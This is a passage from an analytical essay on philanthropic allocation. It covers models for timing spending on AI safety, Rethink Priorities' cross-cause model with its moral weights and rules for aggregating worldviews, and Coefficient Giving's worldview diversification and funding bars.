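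Defenders of other causes reply that they were only testing the claim that AI makes those causes useless. They refute that claim, but the objection still holds, because refuting it doesn't settle the choice between whole causes. The risk that AI will undercut a project matters more when choosing within a cause. A foundation that has already set money aside for animals can't use AI's importance to choose between a law that takes effect in 15 years and a campaign that frees hens next spring, but it can use those dates. An allocator who applied a single discount to every project, perhaps the 40% discount for AI in Rethink Priorities' model, would miss this difference and the projects that AI makes more valuable.

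### When to spend on AI safety

Timelines also affect how quickly people who do choose AI-risk research should spend. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a model of a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Each year the funder spends some of its capital on research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. With M for capital, r for the rate of return, and x_R and x_I for yearly spending on research and influence, capital changes by

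rM − x_R − x_I

Research and influence build up with spending and decay over time. With the values that Cook guessed, the stock of research R grows each year by

x_R^0.3 − 0.03R

With an exponent of 0.3, doubling spending adds only 23% to the amount of new research. Returns to influence diminish faster. Influence also has a half-life of about three years, because the companies that listen to safety advocates may lose their lead. It gets more expensive as other people compete for it, eventually costing 50 times what it did in 2015.

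The two stocks combine into a level of preparedness, S, which determines the chance of success if AGI arrives that year:

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−l(S − S_0)))

This is an S-shaped curve, and l and S_0 set how steep it is and where it rises. A little preparation achieves almost nothing if the problem is hard. Further preparation then helps a great deal, until the gains tail off. The model multiplies the chance of success in each year by the chance that AGI arrives in that year, applies a 2% yearly discount for other disasters, and searches for the spending plan with the highest total.

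Cook and Corlouer ran the model for three levels of difficulty and three median dates for AGI. The table shows the approximate share of capital spent each year up to 2030 under the best plan.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median date 2030 | Median date 2040 | Median date 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

They concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and up to 35% in some cases. They estimated that funders were then spending at most 3%.

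Greater difficulty raises spending if AGI is close and lowers it if AGI is far off. The S-shaped curve probably explains this. On a hard problem, a funder starts on the flat part of the curve, where small sums do little. With decades left, it can let its capital grow until it can afford to reach the steep part, but with eight years left it has to try to spend enough to get there now. In the model, saving for a later AGI while expecting an early one is seldom the best plan. It is best only if, among other things, the chance of success is very low now and could improve steeply over the next few decades.

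The gains from better timing are modest. The best plan usually does 5% to 15% better than the default of spending only investment returns. A 15% gain would raise a 30% chance of success to 34.5%. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best plan is 39% better for a problem of medium difficulty and a median timeline of 2030, but less than 2% better for a hard problem and a median timeline of 2050.

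In one run, raising the funder's starting capital from $4 billion to $4.4 billion increased its score from 0.317 to 0.332. The score is roughly the chance of success, so the extra $400 million buys about 1.5 percentage points, or nearly 4 points per billion dollars. That is about a thousand times the reduction in risk that AI work needs to match malaria nets, so if the model were right, the comparison with global health would be nearly settled. But the effect of money is an input here too, because it follows from guesses about the current chance of success and the steepness of the curve. Cook says he spent at least five minutes, "sometimes no more", thinking about each of the model's roughly 40 parameters.

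### A result that depended on the unit of money

Phil Trammell, an economist who has modelled how patient donors should time their giving, thought the approach was promising but said it contained mistakes large enough to make its numbers unreliable. One mistake involved the model's "fire alarm", a period just before AGI when funders know it is coming and can spend what they have left. Trammell pointed out that the relative value of spending before and after the alarm depended on whether the modeller counted money in dollars, millions or billions.

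The exponents cause the problem. Cook and Corlouer raise research spending to the power 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it, intending the lower exponent to represent worse returns. Take spending of $100 million a year and leave the model's other terms aside:

| Unit of money | Before the alarm | After the alarm | Apparent advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 251 | 2.5 | Before, by 100 to 1 |
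| Millions | 4.0 | 1.3 | Before, by 3 to 1 |
| Billions | 0.50 | 0.89 | After, by 1.8 to 1 |

The same money does the same things in every row, so a sound model would give one answer.

Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after an alarm, and that the model counts money in millions, which avoids the reversal in the last row. The first point means that this error doesn't affect the table of spending rates, though Cook had not yet worked through Trammell's other criticisms. The error can still affect the finding that an alarm would improve the funder's score by 36% to 56%. Cook planned to use the same exponent before and after the alarm and multiply the later returns by a constant, which would remove the error, but he later wrote that he had never computed the corrected results.

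Trammell also questioned the assumption of a single funder. If several funders respond to one another, the problem becomes a game that is much harder to solve. Cook thought people working on AI risk have similar enough goals for this assumption to be reasonable. Another commenter thought it would clearly be a terrible idea to lower standards enough to spend at the recommended rates, and so suspected some part of the model was wrong. In the model, there is always another project to fund that is slightly worse than the last, but real funders may run out of projects that do any good, or get a reputation for waste.

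In November 2022 Cook added a simulation that drew nearly all the parameters at random instead of using single guesses. The best constant spending rate was 4% to 6% a year, and the best plan with one change of rate was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. The simulation used the same returns before and after the alarm, so it avoids the error with units. It used few samples, but it is a better guide than the 35%, which depends on AGI being both close and hard to make safe.

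### Spending now or saving

The 3% figure is now out of date. Cook and Corlouer based their $4 billion estimate on a total of about $32 billion held by donors in effective altruism, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed within weeks of publication. Their main model assumed that capital would grow smoothly, initially at 20% a year, and did not allow for such a loss.

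Other donors have since sped up. Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and are on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It gives shorter timelines as one of its reasons. Cari Tuna, who funds much of its work with Dustin Moskovitz, said in a conversation published by Stanford PACS that the couple are approaching a "spend-down rate", which would eventually use up their fortune. Donors' fortunes have also been changing quickly, so it isn't clear what share of the capital available for AI safety they now spend each year.

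The prospect of new donors is another reason to give early. Suppose returns are logarithmic in what the whole field spends each year, investments return r, the field's spending grows by g, and there is a chance h that money becomes useless before next year. Waiting a year is then worthwhile only if

(1 + r) × (1 − h) > 1 + g

With a 20% return, a 10% chance of money becoming useless and no growth in the field's spending, the expected value of waiting is 1.08 times that of giving now, so the donor should wait. If the field's spending doubles instead, investments would have to return more than 122% to justify waiting.

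New money on that scale is plausible. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, the chief executive describes a scenario in which owners of new AI wealth give away 10% of their assets a year, or roughly $40 billion across all causes. *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, written in December 2025 by someone who normally gives away 50% of income, considers drawing on savings to give more now because of this expected money. Organisations also need time to hire and plan, so early money can help them use later money well. If it does, the later dollars will lose less value than the formula implies, because there will be more good projects to fund.

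The same reasoning extends to global health. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that AI, if handled safely, could make the world so much richer that poor countries need less aid. Shorter timelines are therefore a reason to spend a fixed health budget sooner, though the funder gives more weight to the new funding it expects from other donors.

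Individual donors can use a simpler method. *Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines* assumes that money is worthless after AGI and that a donor who knew the date would give equal amounts each year until then. If AGI is equally likely to come in five years or in ten, the donor spreads half the money over five years and half over ten. That means giving 15% of the original sum each year for five years, then 5% a year for the next five if AGI hasn't arrived. With a median of seven years and a realistic spread of dates, the donor starts by giving about 20% a year.

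It ignores investment returns, and one commenter objected that funds betting on AI might return 50% to 100% a year. The reply was that a few years of very high returns are poor evidence about the next few, since other investors have seen them too. That seems a fair warning about forecasts, but a donor with good independent reasons to expect such returns would have a much stronger case for waiting to give.

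When to give also depends heavily on what money can buy around the time AGI arrives. Cook thinks capital will most likely be useless after AGI and favours giving more aggressively. An earlier model, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, instead assigned value to any money donors had left when AGI arrived. Some people in AI safety want to hold tens of billions of dollars until AI systems can do most of the research, then spend it on computing power to run them. A donor who expects that to work should save more now. The part of Cook and Corlouer's model that could have tested the idea has the faulty units.

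## Rethink Priorities' model for dividing money across causes

Cook and Corlouer's model covers only AI safety, so donors can't use it to divide money between AI safety and other causes, such as bed nets or campaigns for hens. Rethink Priorities, which works on all of these causes, has built a model that scores them on one scale. Since May 2026, the organization has used the results to divide donations through a pooled fund called the Cross-Cause Fund.

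### The 2023 model

In 2023, as part of a series on risk and uncertainty, Rethink Priorities published the fund's predecessor, a software tool for estimating cost-effectiveness in different cause areas. The researchers wanted to know whether anyone who maximises expected value must put preventing existential catastrophe first, and what priorities other decision rules would lead to.

Rethink Priorities found that campaigns to free hens from cages are cost-effective under nearly every reasonable type and level of risk aversion it considered. The cost-effectiveness of existential-risk projects depends much more on the donor's attitude to risk. Suppose a dollar spent on hens does 1 unit of good for certain, and a dollar spent on preventing extinction has a one-in-a-million chance of doing 10 million units. The second dollar does ten times as much good in expectation, but it almost certainly does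 nothing. A donor who gives less weight to tiny chances may prefer to fund the hen campaigns.

### Estimating what each fund achieves

The model compares funds rather than whole causes, partly because projects within a cause differ so much. It launched with eight funds (Rethink Priorities, 2026). GiveWell's All Grants Fund and the Lead Exposure Action Fund cover global health. The EA Animal Welfare Fund and two funds run by the Navigation Fund cover animals. Longview Philanthropy's funds for AI and nuclear weapons, and Sentinel Bio, cover catastrophic risks.

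Rethink Priorities first estimates what an extra dollar achieves at each fund, in units that suit the fund's work. For health funds, these are years of life saved, years of disability averted and income gains. For animal funds, they are years of suffering averted, counted separately for chickens, fish, shrimp and other invertebrates. For catastrophic-risk funds, they are expected years of human life. According to its *Methodology*, the researchers run thousands to millions of simulations, so each fund gets a distribution of possible results instead of a single figure.

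The estimate for cage-free campaigns, for example, required a lot of judgement. Laura Duffy, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, started with two figures for The Humane League, a charity that runs such campaigns. Animal Charity Evaluators estimated that the charity's work in 2025 helped 11 hens per dollar, with a range of 2 to 44. The charity itself reported 2 hens per dollar between 2015 and 2024. Duffy thought the charity's figure was too low because it ignored how much sooner hens left their cages, so she multiplied it by 6 to 15. She then cut the result by 70% because she thought the next dollar would probably do much less than past dollars did on average. She gave the two figures equal weight and got a combined estimate of about 10 hens per dollar, with a range of 3.6 to 29.

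A reader, Vasco Grilo, pointed out that the 11 is also an average for past spending, so it needs a discount too. Duffy agreed that the marginal figure is what matters, but said averages were the best she could find. She also thought other inputs affected the final split more, which is true of the weights that convert benefits to hens into human terms.

### Putting animals and people on one scale

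Those weights belong to a worldview, a bundle of moral and empirical assumptions that together favour one kind of giving. In the current version, a year that a person lives with a disability has a weight of 1, and each worldview sets the weight of everything else against that. (At launch the base unit was a year of human life.)

Each worldview now has two numbers for a species: the probability that its welfare matters at all, and how much a year of its suffering counts if it does. Multiplying them gives the expected weight, but the model keeps them separate because the difference matters to risk-averse donors. If there is a 50% chance that chickens feel nothing, helping them might do no good, a risk that donors would not face if chickens certainly suffered but half as much as people.

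Suppose a dollar buys 0.01 years of healthy life from a health fund, or spares hens 10 years of suffering through an animal fund. If there is an 80% chance that hens matter, and a hen's year counts a tenth as much as a person's if they do, the animal fund scores

10 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.8

The animal fund's score is 80 times the health fund's. If a hen's year counts only a thousandth as much, the animal fund scores 0.008, slightly less than the health fund.

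Reasonable people disagree by far more than a factor of a hundred about how much moral weight animals have relative to people. Rethink Priorities draws on its own Moral Weight Project, which compared how much welfare different species are capable of. Grilo says the estimates in a book on the subject by Bob Fischer, a Rethink Priorities researcher, are roughly proportional to the number of neurons raised to the power 0.188. A shrimp has about a millionth as many neurons as a person, so this rule gives it about 7% of a person's moral weight. If moral weight were proportional to the number of neurons, a shrimp would have about a millionth of a person's, which is about 75,000 times less than 7%.

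Donors can try their own weights in Donor Compass, a short quiz that runs a version of the model. One option gives animals no weight. Grilo objected that the next one up gives shrimp 0.1% as much weight as a person, which leaves out everyone who thinks shrimp matter, but far less than that. Rethink Priorities replied that the quiz is a simplification and that the advanced mode accepts any figure.

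### Later benefits and the effects of AI

A worldview also determines how much later benefits count. The model divides the future into six periods, the last of which starts 500 years from now. At launch each worldview had one weight between 0 and 1 for every period. With b for the benefit in a period and w for its weight, a fund's score was

w_1·b_1 + w_2·b_2 + … + w_6·b_6

The current version replaces that weight with two factors. The wash-out factor allows for effects that fade, or for a future smaller than the researchers assumed. The cluelessness factor, based on the philosophers' case for cluelessness, reduces or removes effects when we may have no idea whether they are good or bad overall.

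The model now treats AI differently too. At launch, the researchers cut the score of every fund outside AI safety by 40% to account for both catastrophe and the chance that AI makes other work pointless. Marcus Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, chose this figure after informally asking several people, including some at AI companies. He called it an approximation without a rigorous model behind it.

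Each fund now has its own multiplier, which can be above 1 if AI is likely to make the work more effective, and the researchers model extinction separately. This is an improvement because a single discount ignores how soon each project produces benefits.

### Three kinds of risk aversion

The remaining part of a worldview is its attitude to risk, which turns a fund's whole distribution of results into one score. Rethink Priorities distinguishes three ways of being risk-averse. Suppose a donor could spend $1 million on nets and save 200 lives for certain, or spend it on AI-risk research and have a 1-in-20-million chance of preventing 8 billion deaths, which is 400 lives saved in expectation.

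| Kind of risk aversion | What the donor wants to avoid | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the worst | The worst states of the world, whatever causes them | AI-risk research |
| Difference-making | Doing no good, or doing harm | Nets |
| Ambiguity aversion | Relying on probabilities that are unknown or very uncertain | Nets |

A cautious donor may fund work with only a tiny chance of preventing extinction if they most fear extinction, but will not if they most fear wasting the money.

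Even people who know the subject well can confuse avoiding the worst with difference-making. Grilo argued that if a campaign for hens might greatly increase or greatly reduce suffering among insects, it makes the worst outcomes more likely than doing nothing does. Another commenter, Michael St Jules, replied that this treats the outcome of doing nothing as fixed, although a world without the campaign is also very uncertain. If the campaign's outcome were treated as fixed instead, the same reasoning would count against doing nothing. Grilo eventually agreed that both calculations were wrong. Someone who wants to avoid the worst should compare all the ways the world could turn out with and without the campaign. Only a difference-making donor has a reason to use doing nothing as the baseline.

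The model can also give less weight to a fund's most extreme results. One setting counts results up to the 97.5th percentile in full and progressively discounts those above it. Suppose a fund does 1,000 units of good in 1% of simulations and 1 unit in the rest, for an average of about 11. If the setting cut the top results to a tenth, the average would fall to about 2. A fund that did 5 units in every simulation would then rank first instead of second. Rethink Priorities says the 97.5% threshold is a judgement call and that another would have given different results.

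### Combining worldviews that disagree

Every fund now has a score under every worldview, and each worldview has a credence, the probability that the researchers give it. The researchers still need a rule for turning the scores into one decision. Rethink Priorities' *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization* (Davis, 2025) argues that the available rules can lead to very different decisions even when the facts and credences are the same.

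Take two worldviews. View A has a credence of 0.2, and under it AI-risk research scores 1,000 and animal welfare 1. View B has a credence of 0.8, and under it AI-risk research scores 1 and animal welfare 10. One rule is to weight each score by credence and add:

- AI-risk research: 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 1 = 200.8
- Animal welfare: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.2

Philosophers call this maximising expected choiceworthiness. It gives AI the whole budget, unless returns diminish enough to close a 24-fold gap. Other rules give very different answers:

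| Rule | Share to AI | Share to animals |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the credence-weighted score | 100% | 0% |
| Rescale each view's scores to run from 0 to 1, then do the same | 0% | 100% |
| Follow the view with the highest credence | 0% | 100% |
| Let each view control a share of the budget equal to its credence | 20% | 80% |
| Nash bargaining | 22% | 78% |

Under the first rule, AI would get all the money even if view A had a credence of only 1%. This is the fanaticism problem again, but caused by an improbable moral view instead of an improbable outcome. The rule also assumes that a point means the same amount of good under both views. If view A's scores were 1 and 0.001 instead, it would still favor AI by the same ratio, but the totals would be 1 for AI and 8 for animals. The two views don't determine which set of numbers is right.

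Rescaling removes this dependence on units, but it also discards how much more is at stake according to one view than the other. A donor who thinks those differences are real will consider this a serious drawback.

Nash bargaining, named after the mathematician John Nash, treats the views as parties negotiating over the budget. If no deal would mean no spending, and a is the share that goes to AI, the rule picks the a that maximises

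(1 + 999a)^0.2 × (10 − 9a)^0.8

The bracketed expressions are the value of the division under views A and B, and the exponents are the credences in those views. The maximum is at about a = 0.22.

Here bargaining gives almost the same result as splitting by credence. The results differ when there is a good compromise. For example, suppose the options also include a pandemic fund that scores 900 under view A and 9 under view B. Splitting the budget 20:80 between AI and animals is worth 200.8 under view A and 8.2 under view B. Giving everything to the pandemic fund is better under both views, and Nash bargaining selects it. Splitting by credence gives the pandemic fund nothing, because each share goes to the option that scores highest under one view.

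Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* surveys these rules and others, including several kinds of voting. The organisation doesn't think any of them is clearly correct, so it gives each rule a credence and averages the allocations they recommend. The model launched with nine rules and now has six, including Nash bargaining and maximising expected choiceworthiness.

Averaging prevents any one rule from controlling the whole budget, but the result depends on how much credence the donor gives each rule. In the two-view example, a donor who divides credence equally between the first rule and splitting by credence gives AI 60%, while one who puts 10% on the first rule and 90% on splitting gives it 28%. Rethink Priorities advises against putting more than half on any single rule. Its *Frequently asked questions* page adds that the organisation favours bargaining, partly to stop one extreme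 view from taking over.

### Dividing the budget $2M at a time

The researchers divide a hypothetical $200M in 100 steps of $2M. At each step, a rule allocates the money to the funds it scores highest, and those funds' scores then fall to reflect diminishing returns. Suppose the AI fund scores 10 and loses a tenth of its score each time it receives $2M, while an animal fund scores 8. The AI fund receives the money in the first three steps, which lowers its score to about 7.3, so the animal fund receives the fourth $2M. For a single worldview, repeating this process approximates the equal-margins condition.

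The fund is still far smaller than $200M. Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first round distributed more than $700,000, about a third of a single step. Diminishing returns give little reason to divide a sum that small, or an individual donor's gift. Rethink Priorities answers that each gift is part of a "megadonor's" spending, and that the total does affect the best split. This argument works only if the rest of the money arrives or other donors adjust to fill the gaps. Disagreement between worldviews is a better reason to divide a small fund, since splitting by credence in each worldview would divide a sum of any size.

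Rethink Priorities also claims that a 0.001% improvement in the effectiveness of hundreds of millions of dollars could justify spending $1 million on modelling. The arithmetic is wrong, because 0.001% of $200 million is $2,000, and the improvement would have to be at least 0.5% to justify $1 million. That is still modest if causes differ as much as most people in the field think, but the model has to influence far more than $700,000 to repay its cost.

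### The recommended split

Rethink Priorities announced the fund on 20 May 2026. The split, which it had last revised on 18 May, gave 46% to animal welfare. The researchers had used 14 worldviews. Five of these, which together held 30% of the credence, were "clueless" worldviews that gave no weight to anything more than 100 years away.

The split has since changed. In mid-August, a reader who questioned it said that AI risk was getting about a third of the fund, twice as much as global health, and that animals were getting two and a half times as much as health. Those rounded figures imply about 42% for animals and 17% for health.

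The same reader found it hard to accept that animals should get so much more than people. Rethink Priorities explains that some animal projects help very large numbers at low cost, and that their effects are easier to observe than those of work on catastrophic risks. The share for animals is limited because Rethink Priorities gives weight to the possibility that animals matter much less than people, and because the best animal projects run out of room for more funding sooner than health projects do. These points don't resolve the objection for someone who rejects the moral weights, but that person can enter lower weights for animals in Donor Compass and see what changes.

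Another reader thought the animal share was too high because AI might soon make today's animal projects irrelevant. Davis replied that raising the AI discount from 40% to 90% doesn't give AI funds much more money. It also reduces the total for catastrophic risks, probably because the discount also applied to biosecurity and nuclear weapons.

Raising the discount from 40% to 90% cuts the other funds' scores to a sixth of what they were. This changes the first choice only in worldviews where another fund led AI by less than six to one. An animal fund that led AI by 50 to 1, for example, would still lead by about 8 to 1. Davis adds that the outcome also depends on risk attitudes, since a donor who dislikes long shots won't start to like them just because safer options have become less effective.

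### Any weight on the distant future

The weight given to the period beyond 500 years affects the result much more. When a reader asked whether the allocation would change sharply between giving that period no weight and giving it a little, Duffy confirmed that it can.

Suppose a dollar given to a catastrophic-risk fund adds 0.02 years of life over the next century and 10,000 years of life after year 500. The fund scores 0.02 if life after year 500 gets no weight, and 1.02, about 50 times as much, if it gets a weight of one ten-thousandth. No one can say which weight is better, but in this example the choice affects the fund's score more than anything its managers do.

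Duffy replied that using several worldviews avoids having to choose one weight for everything. Attitudes to risk also matter. If a fund might increase the danger, a very risk-averse worldview may rule it out even with a weight of only 1% on the last period, because the harm would also be permanent. This helps keep the decision from resting on one number, but much of it then depends on the 30% credence in clueless worldviews, which is also a judgement.

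The estimated benefits depend on the "time of perils" view, which the researchers largely adopted and Thorstad disputes. Duffy said this assumption made the calculation manageable and represented catastrophic-risk work in a way that people in the field would consider fair. She also called it a weakness and hoped to include other paths the risk could take later. Fairness to the field is a poor reason to use the assumption in a model that compares the field with others, because donors also need to weigh the critics' doubts about it.

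### How much of the risk comes from AI

The model also has to divide the total risk of extinction among AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons. Rethink Priorities' researchers say on the *Cross-Cause Fund* home page that this makes them less confident in the split among catastrophic-risk funds.

If each fund removes a fixed fraction of the risk it works on, its score is proportional to that risk. Suppose AI accounts for 80% of the total risk and pandemics for 20%. Changing the split to 90% and 10% raises the AI fund's score by an eighth but halves the pandemic fund's. On the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the median estimate of AI's share varied by much more than 10 percentage points, depending on how fast AI progresses.

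Because these risks also overlap, Davis could imagine giving biosecurity and nuclear work different AI discounts. A separate multiplier for each fund now makes that possible, though it doesn't determine how much of the risk to credit to each cause.

Even if the shares were known, the model would still need an estimate of how much a grant reduces any of them, which is harder to determine. Rethink Priorities lists this as another uncertain assumption. The same lack of evidence undermined Jones's estimate, and the Cross-Cause model has no new evidence.

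### Side effects on insects

The model leaves out indirect effects, and Grilo argued that for animal charities these could be larger than the direct ones. Hens outside cages need a different amount of feed, which changes how much land farmers use for crops and therefore how many ants and termites live in the soil. Grilo used the weights in Fischer's book to estimate that the effect on these insects is much larger than the benefit to the hens. He had little idea whether this effect was good or bad, because nobody knows whether an ant's life is worth living.

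Duffy replied that the researchers had no framework for estimating such effects evenly across all the funds and it would be irresponsible to speculate about them. Grilo found this inconsistent because the model includes effects more than 500 years away. Nick Laing, another reader, thought people knew so little about either kind of effect that he would leave out both.

Duffy defended the difference by arguing that researchers already have methods for modelling extinction risk, and that people at least agree extinction would be bad. That agreement is worth something, but it concerns only the outcome, and a donor can be as unsure about whether a grant will backfire as about the ants. Grilo's proposal to include the insects, using very wide ranges for the estimates, would at least treat the two cases alike. It might also make it impossible to tell from the model whether cage-free campaigns do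 any good. Rethink Priorities plans to add indirect effects but hasn't committed to including soil insects.

### Who built the model

Laing's own criticism was that a project with perhaps hundreds of subjective choices could lean towards its researchers' sympathies without anyone intending it. He had asked the AI model Claude to rank the interests of the people on the team's web page, and concluded that half had been strong advocates for animals and none had a special interest in global health. He still thought the work was of high quality.

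Davis said the people on that page weren't the main contributors. Carmen van Schoubroeck, who led the project, began her career in effective altruism as a global health researcher, and Davis had started a global health charity, managed an animal fund and supported AI projects. He thought no organisation in effective altruism was unbiased on this question, including his own, and said that was why it published its assumptions. He asked critics to name specific inputs they thought were wrong. Laing answered that a team's background matters most where the evidence is too weak to show which inputs are wrong.

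Rethink Priorities has also received grants or research commissions from the organisations that run seven of the eight funds, all except Sentinel Bio. It discloses this and says it has no part in their grantmaking. Because it has ties to nearly every fund, it has little reason to favour one cause over another, but it could be slower to add competing funds run by other organisations.

Davis is right that a specific mistake is better evidence than a researcher's background, and the exchange over cage-free campaigns shows that publishing the inputs helps outsiders find such mistakes. But most outsiders don't have time to check every input, so they need to know which ones could change the split. At the launch, Duffy said a detailed sensitivity analysis would follow soon, but Rethink Priorities still lists it as in preparation.

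## How Coefficient Giving divides its budget

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It also funds bed nets, vaccine research and campaigns to free hens from cages. Unlike Rethink Priorities, it has no formula for dividing money among these causes. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed more than $1 billion in 2025. Over $200 million came from a range of donors, and the rest came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Meta co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

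Coefficient Giving commits large sums to several worldviews at once instead of backing only the one that looks best. It calls this approach worldview diversification.

### The 2016 argument

Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) starts with the case against its own position. GiveWell's top charity at the time saved a year of human life for about $100. Cage-free campaigns spared over 200 hens per dollar, and if each hen gained two years of life that were 25% better, a dollar bought the equivalent of 100 hen-years. If a hen's year matters as much as a person's, the campaigns did 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the charity. If a person's year matters 100 times as much as a hen's, the campaigns still did 100 times as much good, and if hens don't matter at all, the campaigns did none. Only a narrow range of weights makes the two about equal, so one of them is probably far better.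 A funder doesn't go bankrupt if it backs the wrong one, so it lacks an investor's usual reason to diversify.

His answer depends on two conditions. The first is that informed, reasonable people disagree about the worldviews, and further thought could make any of them look best. The second is that returns to spending diminish steeply. For causes such as farm animal welfare and AI risk, he guessed that beyond tens of millions of dollars a year, spending ten times as much would do only about twice as much good.

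Suppose a funder has ten units of money and ten worldviews, one of which is better than the other nine. One unit of money does one unit of good under each of the nine. The table assumes Karnofsky's guess about returns holds at every level of spending.

| Advantage of the leading worldview | Good done if it gets everything | Good done by an equal split | Good done by the best division | Leader's share in the best division |
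|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 10 | 14 | 15.7 | 53% |
| 10 times | 20 | 19 | 24.5 | 75% |
| 100 times | 200 | 109 | 202 | 99% |

Karnofsky uses the fivefold case and accepts that the argument fails if one worldview is orders of magnitude better than the others. He tends to think that the plausible worldviews are roughly comparable.

He also argues from fairness. If people with different values made an agreement before knowing who would be rich, they might decide that whoever ended up with most of the money should fund everyone's favourite causes up to the point of diminishing returns. On his figures, a rich person who kept only a tenth of the money for their own cause would still do half as much good there as if they had spent it all there, while the other causes would gain enormously. Nobody has made this agreement, so the argument will appeal more to donors who are unsure of their values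 than to those who are confident in them.

Karnofsky's other reasons for diversifying are practical. A funder with experienced staff in several fields can move quickly if it changes its mind, and it can advise donors who disagree with it. It can also learn from work with quick results, such as criminal justice reform, and apply the lessons to slower work. If its judgement is any good, ten different long shots should produce at least one visible success. But many of these benefits might require only a modest budget in each field. Karnofsky doesn't recommend diversification to someone giving $100 a year, or even $100,000.

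### Dividing the capital

In January 2018 Open Philanthropy described a plan to divide its capital into "buckets", each with its own standard for grants. One would aim to improve the long-term future, one to help people in the nearer term, and one to help both people and animals in the nearer term.

Coefficient Giving had considered measuring everything on one scale, but the result can depend on the unit. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a chicken matters 1% as much as a person and a 50% chance that it doesn't matter at all. If the unit is a person, a chicken is worth 0.5% of a person on average, so helping 300,000 chickens is better than helping 1,000 people. If the unit is a chicken, a person is worth 100 chickens on the first view and an astronomical number on the second. The average is then astronomical too, so helping the 1,000 people is better, even though the donor's beliefs haven't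 changed.

A single scale can also make a funder turn down extraordinary opportunities. In one example, cage-free campaigns do the equivalent of 5 years of good for a person per dollar, and GiveWell's charities do 0.002 years. Someone then finds a rare-disease treatment that provides 2 years per dollar. The treatment does 1,000 times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's charities but less than half as much as the campaigns, so a funder with a single scale would reject it. Open Philanthropy thought the intuitive case for funding it was strong.

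To decide the size of each bucket, staff would consider how plausible each worldview was and how much would be at stake if it were right. They would also imagine deals between the worldviews' supporters, such as giving the long-term bucket more money if the risk of civilisation collapsing turned out to be above some level, and less if it was below.

The tentative plan gave at least half of all capital to the long-term future and about 10% to "straightforward charity", which in practice meant GiveWell's recommendations. Karnofsky thought less than 1% for straightforward charity would clearly be too little and more than 50% too much. The other board members shared his intuition but generally not his explanation.

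Actual spending was at first quite different from the 2018 plan. Alexander Berger, now the chief executive, reports in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that through 2022 about 70% went to global health and wellbeing, which includes farm animals, and 30% to longtermist work. He explains that there had been too few good longtermist projects to fund. The plan was about capital the funder would give away over decades, so the early split didn't contradict it.

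The 2025 restatement, Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive view. Its main argument is that they are incommensurable, meaning they can't be compared on a common scale. Coefficient Giving therefore generally divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview, though it says it has no precise formula. It accepts that the result won't be the best by any single standard.

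### How a funding bar works

Within global health and wellbeing, Coefficient Giving compares grants on a single scale. The unit is the good done by giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A year of healthy life counts as 100,000 units, so a grant that provides one for every $100 scores 1,000x, and one that does so for every $50 scores 2,000x. The scale assumes that a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone with a hundredth of the income. Giving cash to someone who lives on $500 a year would therefore score at most about 100x.

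Ideally, the funder sets its funding bar at the score where the year's budget runs out, so the bar rises when the funder has less money and falls when it has more. In *Our planned allocation to GiveWell’s recommendations*, Berger and Oehlsen describe the cut that followed the 2022 fall in Good Ventures' assets. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) gives later figures, up to December 2025, and the July 2026 announcement gives the latest.

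| Date | Funding bar | Cost of a healthy year at the bar | Commitment to GiveWell's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 1,000x | $100 | $350M |
| October 2023 | About 2,100x | $48 | $300M over three years |
| December 2025 | About 2,000x | $50 | $175M for 2026 |
| July 2026 | About 1,000x | $100 | $1B for 2026 |

GiveWell's funding swings so much because many of its opportunities have similar scores. If ten possible grants all score between 1,200x and 1,800x, lowering the bar from 2,000x to 1,000x makes all ten eligible.

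### Why the health bar fell

Coefficient Giving made the July increase mainly because it expects Good Ventures and other donors to give much more to global health in future, when the best opportunities will be harder to find. Spending some of that money early funds more of the good projects each year and gives charities time to grow.

The forecast is very uncertain because it multiplies three uncertain numbers. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) lists them as the value of some very volatile assets, the share that owners will soon give away, and the share of those gifts that will go to health and wellbeing. Coefficient Giving thinks the total is as likely to be much larger than expected as to be low or zero. It calls the $1 billion a one-off surge, so charities that expand because of it could face painful cuts if no other donors follow.

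A second reason was to bring its bar closer to GiveWell's. This is the equal-margins condition applied to two funders. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) says the organization had already cut its threshold from 8 to 6 times its own benchmark. Coefficient Giving calculates that 4.5x on GiveWell's scale is about 1,000x on its own, so GiveWell's 6x is about 1,330x. At those bars, GiveWell's last grant provides a healthy year of life for about $75, compared with $100 for Coefficient Giving's, which is a reason to send GiveWell more money.

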